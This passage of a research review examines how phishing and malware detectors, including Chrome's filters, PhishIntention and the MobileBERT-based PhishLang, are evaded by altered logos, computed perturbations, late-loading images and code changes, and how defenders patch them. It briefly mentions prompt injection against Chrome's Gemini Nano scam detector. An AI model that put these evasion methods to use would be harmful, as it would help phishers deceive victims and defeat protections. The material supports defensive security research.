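| Letters changed to or from capitals | 36% | 11% |
| Different font | 35% | 13% |
| Blurred | 32% | 9% |
| Different colours | 18% | 12% |
| Removed | 11% | 1% |
| All 13 visible changes | 53% | 19% |
| Computed perturbations | 59% | 21% |

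The average for visible changes overstates Phishpedia's robustness because a fifth of the altered pages had rotated logos, which hardly affected detection. If each of the 13 kinds of change counts equally, the average falls to 46%. Changing the colours was almost as damaging as removing the logo, although a person might well accept a bank's logo in the wrong shade of blue.

Phishpedia also missed 32% of the pages that had the genuine logo. One likely reason is that its hand-written domain check compares only the main part of a domain, so a fake Capital One page at "capitalone" with a different ending can pass as genuine. Phishpedia also flagged 8 of the 110 genuine pages on their real domains, partly because its list of domains was incomplete. For example, it had "santander" but not "santanderbank". Better image recognition wouldn't fix these errors in the domain check.

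PhishIntention, by contrast, started low at least partly because some of the genuine pages were home pages with no password form, and it doesn't flag such pages.

An exact copy of a page gets past Phishpedia 32% of the time, a recoloured copy 82%, and a page with no logo 89%. If a phisher earns nothing from pages that Phishpedia catches, the recoloured copy is the better choice as long as it fools at least 39% of the victims who would have trusted the exact copy (0.32 / 0.82). For the page with no logo, the figure is 36% (0.32 / 0.89).

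Phishers don't seem to have used recoloured logos much. These accounted for only 6% of the misses in the manual review. Since Phishpedia misses most recoloured logos, their share would have been much larger if many phishers had used them. A rough calculation suggests that only one or two in a hundred phishing pages had a recoloured logo. The visual detectors were probably safer in 2021 to 2023 than the altered-logo test implies, but only because few phishers were trying to beat them.

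### Computed perturbations

A perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an image, calculated from the detector's workings. The attacker looks for the change that most increases the detector's error without altering any pixel by more than ε. With ε = 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a grey pixel with a value of 100 could end up anywhere from 84 to 116.

In Ji and colleagues' test, perturbations lowered Phishpedia's detection rate only from 68% to 59%. But they calculated each perturbation on one model and tried it on others, as a phisher would who doesn't have the detector and hopes it resembles a model they can get.

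An attacker who has the detector can do far more damage. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*, examined why the developers of PhishIntention and similar systems had reported that such attacks almost never worked. The detectors used a defence called gradient masking. To calculate a perturbation, an attacker needs to know how the detector's output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. The developers hid this by replacing a standard function inside the network with one that rises in steps:

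f(x) = max(0, α × ⌈x/α⌉)

The symbols ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With α = 1, inputs of 2.1, 2.5 and 2.9 all give 3, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output the same, and the attacker can't tell which changes would help. But an attacker who knows about the steps can compute a perturbation with the original smooth function, and it usually works on the stepped version too.

Roh and colleagues attacked each part of PhishIntention this way:

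| Part of the detector | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Finding logos, buttons and forms | Worked on all 901 test pages | Found nothing on 96% |
| Matching the logo to a brand | 87% of phishing pages | 12% |
| Recognising a request for credentials | 99.6% of phishing pages | 16% |

They also attacked DynaPhish as a whole, because one part might still catch a page that fools another. A perturbation that stopped DynaPhish from finding anything on the page cut its detection rate from 76% to 3%. Another, aimed at the logo and credential checks together, cut the rate from 78% to 33%. Adding more checks didn't help much when one perturbation could defeat several of them.

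To test PhishIntention's credential check, Roh and colleagues took a login page and erased everything except the outlines of the boxes that the detector had drawn around the logo, form and button. The network still classified the page as a request for credentials. It had learned to recognize a typical arrangement of boxes rather than a request for a password. The attack needs the password form but not that arrangement, so this learned visual feature has the same weakness as the PDF detector that missed an equivalent notation.

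These attacks require detailed knowledge of at least part of the detector, though some parts are publicly available. Roh and colleagues also accepted some visible perturbations without testing whether victims would stay on the page. They reasoned that the detector runs automatically and that a phisher could remove the perturbations soon after the page loads.

Some attacks avoid this problem by visibly changing the logo while keeping it recognisable. In 2024, Hao and colleagues attacked visual detectors with logos set in new fonts or redrawn by an image generator. The accompanying *USENIX24 Supplementary Materials* reports that the stepped function did not protect against this attack either.

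Other defences look more promising. Slightly blurring each screenshot before analysing it made Roh and colleagues' perturbations less effective without reducing accuracy on ordinary screenshots. Training on altered images can also help. Shaikh added screenshots with compression marks, scaling differences and other common accidental distortions to a detector's training data, which lowered its false positive rate by 11% relative to the earlier version. But attackers can choose changes that weren't in the training data, and malware detectors trained on one set of changes were much weaker against changes they hadn't seen.

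Phishers may have little reason to calculate a perturbation. If a blurred logo works, they don't need the calculation. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that building a tool to produce many varied attacks with no telltale pattern in common takes more effort than calculating a perturbation.

### The same argument about ad blockers

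The same debate arose over ad blocking a few years earlier. Most ad blockers use lists of hand-written rules that match the addresses and code of known advertisements. Publishers repeatedly change the code, and volunteers update the rules in response.

In 2017, Storey, Reisman and colleagues proposed in *The Future of Ad Blocking* that ad blockers look for what people see, such as the label that marks an advertisement. Law and industry rules require advertisements to be recognisable to people, so publishers could rewrite their code as often as they liked but would have to keep the label. The researchers thought this could help end the arms race between publishers and ad blockers.

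Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues replied in 2019 with *AdVersarial*. They agreed that an ad blocker has to look at the displayed page to escape tricks in the code, but doing so makes it vulnerable to tricks in the image. They attacked seven visual ad detectors with altered advertisements, labels and ordinary page content, and succeeded every time. They also showed that an altered picture in one person's Facebook post could make the ad blocker hide somebody else's post. They argued that visual detection would probably start a new arms race that favoured the advertisers, rather than end the existing one.

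Phishing detectors are in a somewhat better position than ad blockers. An ad blocker runs on the user's computer, so an advertiser can copy it and test attacks against it for as long as necessary. A phishing detector that runs on a company's servers is harder to study, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that a phisher may learn that a page was detected only when it appears on a blocklist. However, no law requires phishers to display an accurate logo, so they can alter it as much as victims will accept.

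### Logos that load late

A phisher can also leave the logo unchanged and exploit the timing of the detector's screenshot. PhishIntention takes its screenshot about two seconds after opening a page, but by one estimate the average page takes 7.2 seconds to load. If the logo appears after the screenshot, it is missing from the image the detector analyzes, but a visitor who waits will still see it.

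Yuan and colleagues altered 24 phishing pages that PhishIntention had detected, making the logo either appear gradually from top to bottom or start blurred and become sharp. When a quarter or less of the logo was visible, PhishIntention and Phishpedia detected none of the pages. Even the strongest blurring was less effective, getting 62% of the pages past PhishIntention and 50% past Phishpedia.

The attacker in this test didn't know how the detectors worked and made no queries to them. The drawback for the attacker is that the victim has to wait a few seconds. But the sample is small, and the researchers took a screenshot at each stage of loading, whereas a phisher would have to guess when the detector would take its screenshot. A detector could defeat a short delay by waiting longer, but a company that scans huge numbers of pages would then get through fewer of them.

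VisualPhishNet compares whole pages, and hiding the logo didn't make it less accurate. It missed 9 of the 24 original pages and only 7 of those without a logo, apparently because some pages then looked more like another company's login page. Combined changes to logos and backgrounds got half of the pages past it. It was also the weakest learned detector on Ji and colleagues' ordinary phishing pages, so its resistance is less useful than it seems.

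The test also included PhishLLM, a detector from 2024 that uses a large language model to identify which brand a page is imitating. A language model can identify far more brands than any list of logos covers, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of Phishpedia and PhishIntention. PhishLLM resisted better, but it still detected only about 30% of the pages when a quarter of the logo or less was visible. Hiding parts of the background lowered its detection rate by up to 10 percentage points, because it also uses other information on the page. Newer models are much better at interpreting images and might recognise a bank from the rest of its login page when the screenshot doesn't contain the logo.

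Yuan and colleagues then showed 247 people videos of loading pages, told them that phishers may tamper with loading to evade detection, and asked how far they would trust each page. Participants trusted 72% of the pages at least somewhat. This stage of the study didn't include normally loading pages, so it can't show how many victims phishers lose in total by delaying a page. But trust fell slightly with a longer delay. When the logo appeared from top to bottom, it dropped from 78% with a two-second delay to 71% with a five-second one. A phisher who needs the extra three seconds would lose about a tenth of the victims.

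Other participants might not have noticed anything. In an earlier part of the study, before anyone had mentioned phishing, the same people compared normal and delayed versions of a page and rated 73% of the pairs as similar or identical.

The researchers proposed a browser extension that looks for page elements designed to appear late. VisualPhishNet's developers suggested checking the page only when the visitor submits information, which would also help because the logo has to be on the screen by then to persuade anyone.

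### What people notice

Recolouring a logo to evade Phishpedia would benefit an attacker if the altered page still fooled at least 39% of the people the original would have fooled. Nobody has directly measured that share. Ji and colleagues checked 500 of their altered images by hand but ran no user study. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* comes closest because its two experiments included 28 of the 100 pages from the commercial detector's records.

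The evasive pages fooled about three-quarters as many participants as ordinary phishing pages did, well above 39%. After allowing for differences between participants and for how well they knew each brand, the odds of recognising an evasive page were still about 1.6 times the odds for an ordinary phishing page.

The different brands in the two sets are not this comparison's only weakness. The researchers said the 28 pages got past the detector, but it had rated them uncertain and sent them to analysts. Pages that it passed as harmless with high confidence might have needed heavier changes and put off more people.

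The participants' comments suggest why altered logos do little to alert people to phishing. Of 737 comments explaining why a page looked like phishing, 38% mentioned the text, often a spelling mistake. Layout and the page's function each came up in 23%, and images in only 9%. Even for the evasive pages, where the phishers had often blurred, cropped or replaced the logo, only 9% of the comments mentioned the logo.

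The best-performing visual detectors therefore rely on logos, which people seldom mention when they explain their suspicions. A logo may still reassure visitors without their thinking about it, and many who trusted a page said only that it looked right. But a logo is a conserved feature only if people notice when it is wrong, and most seem not to check.

People who said they visited a company's website sometimes or often were slightly worse at judging pages that carried its name, with odds of a correct answer about 16% lower. The researchers suspected that familiarity made them overconfident. One participant, who had been checking a Wells Fargo account just before the study, was sure that a fake Wells Fargo page was real.

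## What happened when Chrome added an image model to its phishing filter?

Most of the visual detectors that researchers have attacked were prototypes that few phishers had any reason to evade. Phishers have more reason to evade the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which has billions of users. The filter relied on hand-engineered features for years, and by 2023 Google had added a small neural network that classifies a screenshot of the page. Researchers attacked the filter before and after the change, and one team measured how much phishing it caught.

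Chrome first checks a page's address against the Google Safe Browsing blocklist, and its phishing filter then scores pages that aren't on the list. If the score is high enough, Chrome reports the page to Google's servers, which make the final decision. Confirmed phishing pages go onto the blocklist, which also protects people who use Firefox and Safari.

### The older filter

Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, took the older filter apart. It measured three kinds of property:

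- **The address**, such as its ending and the words in it.
- **The page's structure**, such as whether it has a password box, and what share of its links and forms lead to other domains.
- **The text**, in words and phrases of up to five words.

Google's engineers had chosen what kinds of thing to measure, and training on about ten million addresses set the weights. The filter had 2,130 rules. One was a constant, and each of the others had a weight and between one and four features. To score a page, the filter multiplied each rule's weight by its feature values and added up the results:

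x = w₁ + Σ (weight of rule × product of its feature values)

score = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Yes-or-no features count as 1 or 0, and proportions fall in between. Suppose the constant w₁ is −1 and a rule with a weight of 2 multiplies "has a password box" by the share of links that are external. On a page with a password box and 80% external links, the rule adds 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6. If a suspicious word adds another 0.9, x is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. The filter flagged pages that scored at least 0.5, so it would flag this one. A word typical of legitimate pages, with a weight of −2, would lower the score to 0.38.

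The filter ran on the user's own computer to check pages as they opened, so anyone who installed Chrome had a copy. Google disguised the features by storing them as hashes, which are codes that can't be calculated backwards. Liang and colleagues still worked out what most of the codes stood for with about a day of computing. They fully recovered 1,807 of the rules (84.8%) and parts of another 196.

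They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all 100 got past the filter. Adding six words or phrases to a copy of Chase Bank's login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. Visitors couldn't see the added text, although Google's developers had thought that disguising a page this way would spoil it for victims.

Lei, Chen and colleagues tested a later version of the filter in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (2020). The filter flagged only 305 of 3,000 phishing sites, and all 305 evaded it after small changes to their code. The changes worked whether the attacker knew the rules and their weights, knew only the rules, or saw only the scores. Altering a page took less than a second on average, and the altered pages looked identical to the originals, pixel for pixel.

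Google retrained the filter daily, according to Lei and colleagues, but an attacker who knew only the rules could evade it without the weights. Google seems to have kept the same features for a long time. Both teams counted 2,130 rules, with the same numbers of hashed address and text features, in browser versions 27 releases apart. An outdated feature list might explain why the filter caught only a tenth of the phishing sites, but it's hard to tell without a comparable detection rate from when the list was new.

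Lei and colleagues also tried some of their altered pages on TrafficLight, a phishing detector from the security company Bitdefender. TrafficLight had flagged 32 of the original pages. It still caught all 32 after changes by an attacker who knew Google's rules in full, but only 6 after changes by an attacker who had seen nothing but scores. The attacker with full knowledge needed only a few changes, all specific to Chrome's filter. The less informed attacker had to change more of the page, and those changes also got most of the pages past TrafficLight.

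### A screenshot of 48 by 48 pixels

Lei and colleagues recommended adding features based on a page's appearance. Liang and colleagues had recommended deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. They argued that an attacker who copied such a network still couldn't work out how its learned features related to the original page.

The model that Google added was both visual and deep. Three members of Liang's team, working with new colleagues, then showed that this wasn't enough. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, extracted the new model from the browser and described how it works:

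1. Chrome takes a screenshot of the page and shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels.
2. It enlarges the result to 224 by 224 pixels, the size the network accepts.
3. The network produces 19 scores, one for harmless pages and 18 for types of phishing.
4. If any phishing score exceeds its threshold, Chrome treats the page as suspicious.

Google had hashed the names of the 18 types, but Miao and colleagues inferred from the results that the types probably correspond to commonly imitated companies such as Microsoft and Netflix.

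Shrinking the screenshot removes most of its detail. If the original is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each pixel in the smaller image replaces about 900. A logo 160 pixels wide and 45 high shrinks to about eight pixels, so the network has to rely mostly on colours and layout. The network is therefore more like VisualPhishNet, which compares whole pages, than like the logo detectors that did better in Ji and colleagues' comparison.

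Miao and colleagues collected 135 real phishing pages that the image model flagged, and computed a perturbation for each. All 135 perturbed pages evaded the model and still worked as login pages. Once the attackers had the network, they could calculate how each pixel affected its scores, so they didn't have to understand the learned features.

The older part of the filter had flagged only 20 of the 135 pages, and the 2016 attack still worked on those. The image model had caught the other 115, which the hand-engineered features missed, and this is good evidence that adding it helped. But the sample included only pages that the image model had caught, so we can't tell from it which part detected more phishing overall.

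Each perturbation to evade the image model took an average of 10.7 minutes to calculate on an ordinary computer, while Lei's attack on the older filter took less than a second. That is still little time to spend on a page that a phisher can reuse. However, Miao and colleagues calculated each perturbation for a screenshot of a particular size, so it may not work in a browser window of another size.

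The perturbations were also visible in principle. Miao and colleagues showed 23 computer science students altered and unaltered phishing pages for five seconds each and asked them to point out anything abnormal. The students correctly located a change on 34% of the altered pages, but they also reported changes on 33% of the unaltered ones. Ordinary visitors would probably notice less, since they wouldn't be looking for alterations. The researchers didn't ask the students whether they would trust the pages.

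Two simple defences helped the model detect many of the altered pages again. When Miao and colleagues retrained it on 50 of them, it caught all of the other 85. Smoothing each screenshot to remove fine noise let the model catch 92 of the 135 pages without retraining. The researchers didn't report how either defence affected false positives, and they didn't attack the model again after adding the defences. Other detectors trained on one kind of attack have often failed against another, so the perfect score on the 85 pages probably overstates the protection from retraining.

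### How much phishing the filter caught

All of these attacks required skill, and none of the studies found phishers using them. How well the filter worked against ordinary phishing is a separate matter. Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, studied it from 2019 to 2023. They reported in their abstract that it detected only 14% of phishing websites, but this figure appears for two different tests:

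- In May 2020 they opened 300 known phishing pages. Chrome scored 66% of them and flagged 14% of those it scored, or about 9% of the total.
- They also tested six versions of the filter between 2019 and 2023, each on 100 new phishing pages. The last version detected 14%, up from 2% for an early one. (The paper prints these as 0.14% and 0.02%, apparently by mistake.)

Both figures measure only the hand-engineered model, not the image model or the whole filter. The first is close to the 10% that Lei and colleagues found. But Pourmohamad and colleagues reported that the filter missed 96% of a separate set of 100 pages, also from May 2020, so results from samples this small are only rough. They didn't measure false positives.

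The other 34% of the pages in the first test never got a score, and ordinary faults seem to explain most of these cases. According to the browser's logs, the model failed to load in 37% of them, and Chrome didn't capture the page properly in another 22%. Only 11% involved a failure to extract the page's features. Chrome gives up on a page if that extraction takes longer than half a second, so Pourmohamad and colleagues presented the missing scores as a way real attackers were getting around the filter. An attacker could exploit the time limit, but a page can also be slow to analyse without anyone intending it, and this test doesn't show that many attackers exploited the limit.

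### Did the image model help?

Pourmohamad and colleagues also tested whether the filter got new phishing pages onto Google's blocklist, which would protect other people. They put up harmless imitations of phishing pages on new domains, opened them in Chrome and watched the blocklist for seven days. In May 2020 only 1 of the 175 pages they didn't report to Google was blocklisted, compared with 310 of the 315 they did, so the filter was contributing almost nothing to the blocklist.

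The researchers repeated the test in April 2023, when Chrome had the image model, and didn't report any of the pages. Some pages used cloaking, which shows harmless content to automated visitors. Others had no login form and asked visitors to do something else first, such as scan a QR code. Enhanced Protection is an optional Chrome setting that also checks addresses with Google in real time.

| Type of page | Chrome setting | Blocklisted within seven days |
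|---|---|---|
| Login form, random address | Standard | 18 of 35 |
| Login form, address naming a brand | Standard | 16 of 35 |
| Login form, random address | Enhanced | 23 of 35 |
| Login form, cloaked | Standard | 1 of 35 |
| Login form, cloaked | Enhanced | 3 of 35 |
| No login form | Standard | 0 of 35 |
| No login form | Enhanced | 0 of 35 |

Pourmohamad and colleagues reported that, overall, 51% of uncloaked login pages were on the list after seven days, although the numbers in the table come to 54%. Only 10% were on the list within an hour, and none within 30 minutes. A real campaign has many visitors, so Chrome might report its pages more often and get them listed sooner.

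This is a large improvement, but it can't all be credited to the image model. Google had also replaced the hand-engineered model and changed its threshold several times. Google's servers made the final decision, and outsiders couldn't examine how they worked. The test pages also came from one phishing kit in 2020 and three in 2023. To isolate the image model's effect, the researchers would have needed to run the same pages through the filter with the model switched on and off.

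Pourmohamad and colleagues suspected that the filter failed on pages without a login form because it relied too heavily on such forms, either in the page's code or in its appearance. PhishIntention has a similar weakness because its designers required a page to request credentials before it is flagged. Chrome's image model may have learned the same dependence from its training examples, without anyone choosing it. Phishers can exploit this weakness by first showing a page without a form and putting the form one step later. Pourmohamad and colleagues tested such pages because they had seen phishers use them.

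Cloaking seems to have worked against Google's servers rather than Chrome's filter. The filter checks the page as the victim sees it, so a page can't evade it just by showing a harmless version to Google's automated visitors. But the researchers suspected that Google's servers visited the page again before blocklisting it. If so, the servers may have received only the harmless version.

### Why Chrome's model was so small

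A company could make its model harder to extract by keeping it on its own servers, but a model in the browser is harder to fool by cloaking and can check pages that no crawler has found yet. Google security engineers Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) wrote in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* that the average malicious site lasts less than 10 minutes. If so, a blocklist that takes at least half an hour to block a new site is too late for most of them.

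An image model that runs in the browser has to be small and fast enough for an ordinary computer or phone. Chrome's took up about 3 megabytes. Pourmohamad and colleagues reviewed 25 recent academic papers on phishing and concluded that most of the proposed defences were unsuitable for running in a browser. They considered Phishpedia too complex, for example. The limits on size and speed may partly explain the image model's weaknesses, and a larger visual model on a server could use much more detail from the screenshot.

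### Language models in Chrome

In May 2025 Google added a language model, Gemini Nano, which runs on the user's computer. Google first used it to detect fake technical support pages, which tell visitors that their computer has a virus and try to sell them a repair. Chrome runs the model only if a page does something typical of these scams, such as trying to lock the keyboard. Gemini Nano then extracts information from the page, such as its apparent purpose, and Safe Browsing combines this with other evidence to reach a verdict.

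This arrangement uses both hand-engineered and learned features. People chose the signs that trigger the check, so the language model may never check a scam page that avoids all of them. Bawa and colleagues said they were also working on two other possible weaknesses, prompt injection and timing. In prompt injection, a page contains instructions meant to mislead the model. Attackers can also exploit timing against screenshot-based detectors by making a logo load late.

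Attackers can still study a language model on the user's computer. The security company TrendAI reported in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* that Chrome installs Gemini Nano, a 4.27-gigabyte AI model, on suitable desktop computers. It is about 1,400 times the size of the older image model. But copying Gemini Nano wouldn't give an attacker the whole detector, because Safe Browsing makes the final decision.

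In October 2026 Google moved Gemini's page checks to its own servers (Rijo 2026, *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*; Kovacs 2026, *Google Hardens Chrome Against ClickFix Attacks, Insecure HTTP Connections*). Attackers can't extract a model from a server the way Miao and colleagues extracted one from the browser. They can still test pages in Chrome, but they run the same risk of exposure as when they test against Microsoft's cloud antivirus models. The move also reduces privacy, because Chrome can now share the pages people visit with Google, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*.

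Google also introduced a milder warning for pages its system is less sure about. This warning only calls a page suspicious, so a false alarm does less harm and Google can show it at a lower threshold. But even a mild warning could drive customers away from a new, honest site like the bakery's.

The studies from 2016 to 2024 don't show how well this newer system works. Google said in 2025 that Enhanced Protection kept people twice as safe as the standard setting, and by October 2026 it claimed ten times. Hesse (2026) pointed out in *Google Chrome verbessert Schutz vor Phishing und Online-Betrug* that the newer figure compares the average number of warnings shown, not the number of attacks prevented. A filter that raised more false alarms would also score higher on that measure.

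## Do other learned or behavioural features last longer?

A phisher can recolour or blur a logo and probably keep most of the victims, so a page's appearance is easier to change than it first seemed. Researchers have also built detectors that examine the code behind a page, what a program does when it runs, how accounts are connected, or a picture of a program's bytes. For each of these, we need to ask how much an attacker loses by changing what the detector measures.

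| What the detector examines | What the attacker can change | What the attacker has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| A picture of a program's bytes | Anything that leaves the program working | Nothing about how the picture looks |
| A page's code | Anything that leaves the displayed page convincing | Some way to collect the password |
| A program's behaviour | The file's contents, and what the program does while someone is watching | The harmful actions on the victim's computer |
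| Relations between accounts | The account's own profile, and its links to other fake accounts | Contact with real people |

### Malware drawn as a picture

A program file is a long series of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. A greyscale image is a grid of numbers in the same range, from black at 0 to white at 255, so software can turn any file into a picture by treating each byte as a pixel. If the picture is 64 pixels wide, the first 64 bytes form the top row, the next 64 the second row, and so on. A long run of zeros appears as a black band, while compressed data looks like random noise.

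Nataraj, Karthikeyan, Jacob and Manjunath proposed this method in *Malware Images* (2011). They noticed that programs from the same malware family often produce pictures with a similar layout and texture. A classifier can compare these pictures without running the programs or translating them back into readable instructions. Early versions measured texture with fixed formulas, and many later ones use neural networks. In *Security Through the Eyes of AI* (2025), Brosolo, Conti and colleagues count it as an advantage that these networks find features without help from experts. This saves labour but doesn't make the features harder for attackers to change.

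Many malware authors pack their programs, which means compressing or encrypting them and adding a small piece of code that restores the original when the program starts. This hides the text and imported functions that many detectors measure. In *A comparative assessment of malware classification using binary texture analysis*, Nataraj, Yegneswaran and colleagues (2011) reported that the texture method "seems resilient to contemporary packing strategies", based on more than 100,000 samples. All the samples were malware, so the result suggests that texture can help sort packed malware but doesn't show whether it can distinguish packed malware from packed harmless programs.

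Texture might survive packing simply because each packing tool leaves a distinctive pattern. A classifier could then score well by recognising the tool, and fail when the malware's author switched tools. It would also raise false alarms whenever a legitimate company used the same tool.

Zhao and colleagues reviewed phishing detection and malware pictures in the same survey, but the argument for visual phishing detectors doesn't apply to malware pictures. It relies on the fact that a fake page has to resemble its target to deceive people. No victim ever sees the picture of a malware file, so the malware's author loses nothing when the picture changes, as long as the program still works.

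An attacker still can't change every pixel freely, because a pixel may be part of an instruction, and altering it could crash the program. This constraint comes from the program itself, so it equally protects any detector that reads a file's bytes, whether or not it treats them as an image.

In *Attacks on Visualization-Based Malware Detection*, Benkraouda, Qian and colleagues (2021) tested how well the protection works. Earlier attackers had often added bytes in places that a program never uses, such as the end of the file, and a defender can remove those before making the picture. The team instead placed instructions that have no effect between the program's real ones, choosing them to make the picture look harmless to the detector. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, a neural network the team had built themselves.

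In one malware family, 172 of 174 altered files evaded the detector. Each took an average of 78 seconds to prepare, and the added material equalled 36% of the original file's size. Nine of 11 very large programs also evaded it, but each took about six hours to prepare. The attack worked poorly on malware with very little code, which had few places to insert material.

Evading the detector therefore made the file larger and took some computing time. But the detector may have been unusually weak, because the researchers had only about 150 harmless programs. They argued that the altered malware would still work because of how they had built it, but didn't report running it. In the 2026 attack on AdvDA, which also classifies pictures of programs, an attacker who rewrote programs using only the detector's scores succeeded about 13% of the time. The two attackers knew such different things that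 the difference in success rates can't be credited to the newer detector alone.

### Packed files and learned features

*ViPER* (Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) addressed packing with a collection of 200,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious. A standard tool identified 76% of the malware and 73% of the harmless programs as packed, so packing alone is almost useless for telling whether a file is malicious.

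ViPER uses a large image-recognition network pretrained on 142 million ordinary images. The researchers adapted it to malware pictures and trained it to predict whether a file is packed and whether it is malicious. ViPER then uses the first prediction to adjust the second.

The network recognised packing with 97% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on packed and unpacked files. It was much worse at recognising malware. At its normal threshold, it missed 16% of malicious files and flagged 13% of harmless ones. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless files, it detected just 46% of the malware.

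Training the network to recognise packing raised its balanced accuracy on malware only slightly, from 0.850 to 0.852. The picture of a packed file may contain too little information about the program inside. Separate results for packed and unpacked files would help to test this, but Qaiser and colleagues reported only combined ones. They called the general method "evasion-resistant" without attacking their detector. They also didn't split the files by date, so the results don't show how quickly the detector would lose accuracy.

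If learning made image features better, it should at least help when nobody is trying to evade the classifier. Lokhande, Di Troia and colleagues (2026), in *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification*, compared learned and hand-engineered features on the same 17,000 malware files. Their classifiers had to sort the files into 17 families of equal size, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The best results were:

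| Source of the features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hand-engineered image measurements | 77.8% |
| Neural network trained on malware pictures | 74.8% |
| Neural network trained on ordinary photographs | 73.8% |

The hand-engineered measurements described edges, textures and general image statistics, some of which researchers had originally used to detect image spam. An automatic procedure chose the 103 most useful from 6,135 measurements. When 15 classifiers that used hand-engineered features voted together, accuracy rose to 80.2%. A larger vote that included the neural networks reached 78.9%.

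The differences are small, and with only 1,700 test files, each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. But learned features show no sign here of the large advantage they had in recognising logos. Training on photographs may prepare networks better for logos, which look like the things people photograph, than for pictures of bytes. Lokhande and colleagues didn't test harmless programs, newer malware or deliberate evasion, so their comparison can't show which features would last longer.

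### Page code read by a language model

A phisher can rewrite a page's code without changing what visitors see, so features based on code seem unlikely to last. PhishLang uses code anyway because text takes much less computation to process than screenshots. In a test on 5,000 pages, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh found that PhishLang was almost as accurate as PhishIntention, with an F1 of 0.94 compared with 0.95. Including the time to collect each page, PhishLang took 0.9 seconds per page and PhishIntention took 9.9.

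PhishLang first discards most of a page's layout code, keeping scripts and the parts that visitors read or use, such as headings, links, forms and buttons. A small language model called MobileBERT then estimates from what is left how likely the page is to be phishing. The model learned from labelled examples which combinations of content suggest phishing, so nobody had to list them.

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh ran PhishLang from 28 September 2023 to 11 January 2024 on websites that had just obtained security certificates. It scanned 42.7 million domains and flagged 25,796 addresses. They checked 2,500 of these by hand and confirmed that 2,388 (95.5%) were phishing. If the sample was representative, PhishLang raised about 1,200 false alarms, or roughly one for every 37,000 domains. That rate is very low, though many new domains probably look nothing like a login page and so are easy to rule out.

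The training pages came from the collection behind Phishpedia, which Lin and colleagues published in 2021, so they were at least two years old when the trial began. That is encouraging, but the trial mainly measured how often the warnings were correct, not how much phishing PhishLang missed. A detector's warnings can stay correct while it recognises fewer and fewer new pages. Three and a half months is also a short time to observe a decline, and phishers had no particular reason to evade an unknown research system.

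The researchers did find 261 phishing sites that PhishLang had missed but other security services had flagged:

| Reason for the miss | Sites |
|---|---|
| Page not in English | 118 |
| CAPTCHA in front of the page | 82 |
| Harmless-looking first page | 25 |
| Link hidden in a QR code | 36 |

The largest group probably had nothing to do with evasion, since a phisher who targets people in Japan will write in Japanese. Most of the training pages were in English. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh added translation software, a QR code reader and a tool that fills in forms to reach the next page. They did not add a CAPTCHA solver because solving CAPTCHAs automatically can violate a website's terms of service.

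The researchers also compared PhishLang with commercial tools on 500 harmless imitations of phishing pages that they had put up. PhishLang detected 91% of them immediately, compared with 44% for Chrome's Enhanced Protection and 45% for the best of the other tools. After a week, the commercial tools had caught between 65% and 82%. But the researchers had built 400 of the pages around four kinds of evasion they had already studied, and the pages lacked the many visitors and reports that commercial services usually rely on to learn about a page.

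### Six patches

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh then tried to evade PhishLang with changes that other researchers had designed to leave a page looking and working the same. They used all but one of the 16 types, which included adding invisible links and disguising scripts. They left that one out because it altered a part of the page that PhishLang doesn't read. For each of 6,725 phishing pages, an attack program tried different changes, kept whatever lowered PhishLang's score and stopped after at most 35 queries.

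PhishLang missed 899 of the altered pages, or 13%. Its earlier results imply that it missed about 4% of the unaltered ones. The most effective change was disguising scripts, and about a fifth of the pages changed this way went undetected. PhishLang still caught most of the altered pages, but the changes lose the phisher no victims because the pages look the same as before.

The six patches reduced the misses to 91, or 1.4%. For example, PhishLang now ignores elements hidden from visitors and checks whether a form's destination is genuine. Such changes eliminated most of the attacks completely, because the attacker's added material never reached the language model. Retraining weakened most of the remaining attacks but didn't stop them.

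The patched model also flagged 1,778 more addresses when rerun on the trial data, an increase of 7%. This suggests that some real phishing pages already used similar tricks, whether or not they were meant to evade detection. The patched model still missed 29 of the 198 altered pages that rely on scripts to change their behaviour. The researchers collected 411 new examples and retrained it again, which cut the share it missed from about 14% to 3%.

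However, the patches contain hand-written assumptions about how attackers hide things. They work only if PhishLang correctly identifies what a visitor will see, and the winners of the 2021 phishing competition succeeded by exploiting such errors. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh retested the patched version with the kinds of changes it had been patched against, not with new ones designed to evade the patches. The drop to 1.4% therefore shows that defenders can repair known weaknesses, but not how many unknown ones remain.

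### Behaviour, and rules written by a machine

Packing can change nearly every byte of a malicious program, but the program still has to do something harmful when it runs. It may need to copy itself to another folder, set itself to start with the computer, or send stolen files to a server. A defender can observe these actions by running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records which files it opens, which settings it changes and which other programs it starts.

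*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to turn such records into detection rules. The model picked out suspicious behaviour in sandbox reports for 4,307 malicious programs, one report per program, and wrote 13,998 rules to find the same behaviour in other reports. All of the programs had appeared by September 2019.

Many of the rules were bad. One program had changed the computer's internet proxy settings, which the model considered suspicious, but a rule that looked for this behaviour also matched 158 of 7,006 harmless programs. Saul and colleagues therefore kept a rule only if it:

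- had correct syntax
- matched the program it was based on
- matched none of the 7,006 harmless programs
- caused errors on fewer than 10% of files
- finished running within five minutes.

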